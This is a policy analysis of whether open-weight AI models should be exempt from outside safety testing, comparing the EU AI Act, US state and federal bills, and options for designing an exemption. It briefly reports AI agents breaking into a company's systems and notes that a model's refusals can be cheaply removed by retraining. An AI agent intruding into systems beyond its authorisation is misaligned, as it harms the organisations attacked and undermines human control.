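Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can skip outside tests of a model that is no riskier than one already accepted as safe. An exemption for open-source models would instead depend on how the developer releases the model, regardless of what it can do. The EU already has an open-source exemption, but it covers paperwork rather than outside tests. The main American laws on frontier models have no open-source exemption, although the White House reportedly included one in its secret testing framework.

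### What the AI Act exempts

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the AI Act free developers of qualifying open-source models from three duties:

- keeping technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities to request
- giving documentation to companies that want to build the model into their products
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere

Providers of open-source models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Publishing a model reveals little about either, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on general-purpose models.

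None of the three duties involves outside testing. The Act requires developers to evaluate a model only if it has systemic risk, and the exemption doesn't apply to those models, so the Act never excuses a developer from evaluating a model because of its licence. The European Commission confirms in its FAQ that developers of open-source models with systemic risk must notify it and take steps to make the models safe.

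The exemption could still make a dangerous model harder to spot. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if its developer used fewer than 10^25 operations to train it. But the developer of an exempt model doesn't have to keep the test results that would help the Commission decide.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 4 licence doesn't qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. The developer may still verify users' identities for security and prohibit uses that would seriously endanger the public.

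To qualify for the exemption, the developer can't charge for the model or offer it only on its own website with advertisements. But it can sell optional support or a premium version, so a large company could publish a model's weights, make money from related services and still qualify.

### American measures make no exception

The California, New York and Illinois laws cover developers based on computing power and, for the heavier duties, revenue, so releasing a model under a free licence does not by itself exempt its developer. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three sets of thresholds "materially identical".

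Massachusetts may adopt stricter rules. *Senate No. 3224* would require large frontier developers to have an annual audit and update a risk report at least every 180 days. *Amendment #166 to H5562* defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing a model's weights would count. In September 2026 a conference committee was considering the state's AI provisions. Anthropic supported them, while OpenAI objected and suggested annual audits like those in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

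The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification". A developer that first sold a model online and later published its weights would generally have to publish a new transparency report. If the developer was very large, the government could also order an extra outside assessment, but the bill wouldn't require the developer to wait for the result before publishing the weights.

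Another federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, could leave more of this to the states. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined it in November. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would have outsiders check developers' work and let states adopt stronger protections. A state could then presumably set tougher rules for open weights.

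### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so regulators also have to decide who is responsible for the new version. The AI Act puts most duties on a model's "provider", usually its developer, but doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission's guidelines say this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must have used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

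Suppose a developer trains an open model with 3 × 10^25 operations. A company that retrains it with another 1.2 × 10^25 becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk, and has to notify the Commission and evaluate the model. Retraining it with only 0.5 × 10^25 normally doesn't make a company the provider of a new model or trigger those duties.

The Commission's test, which treats a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training computing power, spares hobbyists and small companies. But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Someone can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original amount. Five unrelated groups could also retrain a model in turn, each adding 30%, without any of them passing the threshold. The Commission calls the test indicative, so it could still decide that a small change was significant.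 If it doesn't, nobody has to evaluate the altered version. The original developer's tests therefore need to cover what other people could do by retraining the model, as the Code requires.

Illinois lawmakers considered a clearer rule in an amendment that would have freed the original developer from responsibility for versions made by unaffiliated people. Anyone who made such a version would have been responsible for it if they met the definition of a frontier developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 21 May, deleted this language.

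In the text engrossed by the Illinois General Assembly, the bill's definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. It is unclear whether a company that briefly fine-tunes an open model above 10^26 operations has therefore trained a frontier model, or whether it hasn't because it didn't use that much computing power itself. Opponents of the bill warned that the definition could cover smaller companies that adapt open-source models, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*.

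Even on the broad reading, a small company wouldn't need an auditor, because only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue do. It would still have to publish a transparency report and report safety incidents. But a big bank that fine-tuned an open model for its own staff might need an audit every year. The FRONTIER Act has a similar definition but would exempt most such banks from audits, because it requires them only for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

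Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against a model would also apply to modified versions of it and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone with no connection to these parties who had already downloaded the weights could probably keep using them.

### The case for a wider exemption

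Developers of open models have long complained about the cost of regulation. Stability AI, which makes open image and language models, objected that the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act treated a small improvement to an existing model the same as a powerful new model. The company wrote in *Grassroots innovation in open models* that the proposed duties might suit "a sophisticated corporate developer with a well-resourced compliance department". The final Act addressed much of this objection by requiring evaluation only for models with systemic risk.

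For a developer at the EU's threshold, an outside test looks affordable. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which would add 2% to 4%. Modifying such a model with just over a third of the computing power used to train it would cost about $4.6 million, and the same audit would add 6% to 13%. These figures leave out staff time and any income lost while waiting for the results.

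Most non-profit developers train models well below the threshold. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes its models' weights, training data and code, so researchers can study how the data shapes a model's behaviour. It trained its largest OLMo 2 model with roughly 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Neither the EU nor the American states require outside testing for a project of this size, so an exemption would make no difference to it.

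That may change as computing gets cheaper. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In its comments on the third draft of the EU's Code, Hugging Face disputed the expectation that only 5 to 15 companies would make models with systemic risk, pointing to small teams that reach state-of-the-art performance by building on other people's open models. It also complained that the draft mostly based its requirements on risk rather than the developer's size.

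If outside tests cost every developer about the same, they are a bigger burden for small companies and could leave the market to a few large ones. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the debate in Washington in the summer of 2026, where fear of concentration was also central. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI joined a letter in support of open models from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang's case was that such models are useful both to people who build software in the United States and to those who protect computer systems from hackers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that wide access to powerful AI would prevent a handful of companies and governments from controlling it.

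These companies aren't neutral. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and the other signatories are among the companies whose dominance worries people. But open models do increase competition. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, so prices fall towards the cost of computing.

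Someone can support open models without wanting to exempt them from testing. The Manhattan Institute proposes that leading American developers publish the weights of capable models on a regular schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. In return, antitrust law would let the companies cooperate on safety and on preventing model theft.

### Risks that open developers say they can't test

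The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks. Hugging Face accepted that developers can measure one of them, the risk of cyberattacks, and thought that cooperation could make the cost manageable. But it called the other three an "impossible challenge" for open developers, because scientists hadn't agreed on how to test for them.

Hugging Face cited a study on biological weapons that found no immediate risk from current language models and called for more rigorous methods. It saw no convincing evidence that better models play a major part in online misinformation, and objected that developers could define "harmful" and "manipulation" for themselves. It described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It also argued that a large company could produce results loosely related to these dangers, but small developers that rely on open, collaborative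 science couldn't.

Part of this argument is weaker now than when Hugging Face made it in March 2025. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack shows that losing control of AI agents is a real hazard, though not that a model could permanently escape human control. Testers have also since examined open models for dangerous biological knowledge. The complaint about manipulation is stronger, because testers still have no agreed standard for it.

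Hugging Face wanted the Code to make assessing the three disputed risks optional for every developer until a review two years later, rather than exempt only open models. It also wanted developers to share more of their evaluations and data, which would help small teams that can't design their own tests. If a small developer can't test for a danger itself, that is a reason to give it outside help rather than an exemption, which would leave nobody testing for that danger before release.

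### The case against exempting models by licence

Suppose a developer can release a model under a licence that allows any use or one that allows only research. Only the first is open source under the EU's definition. Someone making a weapon would ignore the licence, so both versions would be equally useful to them. If open-source models were exempt from outside testing, the developer could avoid it by choosing the first, even though more people would probably use the model under that licence.

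An exemption would also help companies that don't need it. Amazon, for example, could easily afford an outside test of its open-weight model Ergo. The EU's condition that the model be free wouldn't exclude Amazon, because a company can offer paid services alongside a free model. Companies would probably use the exemption to save time on models whose weights they already planned to publish. Few would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train just to avoid a $600,000 audit.

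Testing rules may be hard to enforce against foreign developers. Crowell & Moring note that the state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, and the AI Act also applies to developers outside the EU. But a Chinese company with no staff or property in Illinois has little reason to fear a fine there. If only American and European developers tested their open models, their costs would rise, their releases would be delayed, and some users might switch to untested Chinese models. This is a serious argument for keeping the burden on domestic developers small, but a weaker one for exempting them, because a dangerous domestic model is still dangerous even if foreign developers avoid the rules.

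Governments can also put pressure on foreign developers in other ways. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. According to Axios, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips, but didn't support a blanket ban on open weights. Congress has also considered promoting American open-source models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

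### Four ways to design an exemption

Lawmakers who want to spare small open-source developers the burden of mandatory testing could exempt all open models, exempt only the less capable ones, pay for the tests, or make the companies that offer open models to customers responsible for testing them.

| Design | Protects small developers from the cost? | Requires tests before people can download the weights? | Covers large companies? | Reaches foreign developers? |
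|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Yes | No | No | No |
| Exemption below a capability threshold | Yes, below the threshold | Yes, above the threshold | Yes, above the threshold | In law, but enforcement is hard |
| Publicly funded testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if they cooperate |
| Duty on large hosts | Yes | No | Yes, as hosts | Yes, through the hosts |

The White House framework is the closest real case of a full exemption. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework, who said its voluntary review wouldn't apply to open-source or open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies. If one of those companies prepared to publish a model as good at hacking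 as China's GLM-5.3, the framework wouldn't call for a review, even though it exists to examine this danger. The exemption also spares developers little, because they can decline the review anyway.

This design addresses the objections about cost and concentration but not those about danger. It made more sense when open models were far behind the best closed ones.

One option is to exempt open models below a capability threshold, and the AI Act already has a version of this. A developer planning to train an open model with 4 × 10^25 operations has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will pass the Act's compute threshold, often before training begins. If it expects the model to be well behind the best ones, it can submit forecast test scores and argue that the model won't have the "high-impact capabilities" that create systemic risk, but it can't rely on the model's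 safeguards to make that case. If the Commission agrees, the duty to evaluate the model ends, and the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

This looks fair to small developers and doesn't let a large company avoid the rules by choosing an open-source licence. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models at hacking and still dangerous. A fixed threshold for each danger would keep a model like this covered even as others became more capable. Someone would still have to test a model enough to find out whether it crossed the threshold.

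British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to be released. A law could make such publicly funded testing routine by requiring developers to hand over open models above the threshold at least 20 business days before publishing them. If ten of the 30 models expected above 10^26 operations by 2027 were open, testing them at $600,000 each would cost $6 million, less than a tenth of the yearly budget of the UK's AI Security Institute.

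Public funding answers the objection about cost and most of Hugging Face's complaint that small developers can't test for some risks. Taxpayers would also pay to evaluate models from companies like Amazon, unless the law made developers with large revenues pay. Public funding wouldn't create more evaluators, and a foreign developer could refuse to take part. The Manhattan Institute's proposal offers American companies antitrust protection in return for cooperating, but that may be worth little to a Chinese developer.

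A law could forbid any cloud company with more than a million users from selling access to an open frontier model until independent evaluators had tested it. If five such companies wanted to offer a Chinese model, they could split the cost of a $600,000 test and pay $120,000 each. The Chinese developer would pay nothing and wouldn't have to cooperate, because the evaluators could download the weights.

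*SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* describes an August 2026 California bill that would make people who ship or host model weights responsible under the state's rules on labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission treats the person who uploads a model as the provider, not the site that stores it. But if a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product sold there becomes the provider, and would have to evaluate the model if it has systemic risk.

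A duty on hosts would have to be limited to companies that sell access to a running model. Otherwise, Hugging Face might have to arrange tests for thousands of uploads a day. The duty would better protect most customers, since few people own enough high-end chips to run a model like Kimi K3 themselves. But a criminal group could download the weights on the day of release and run them on rented chips without the chips' owner knowing which model the group was using.
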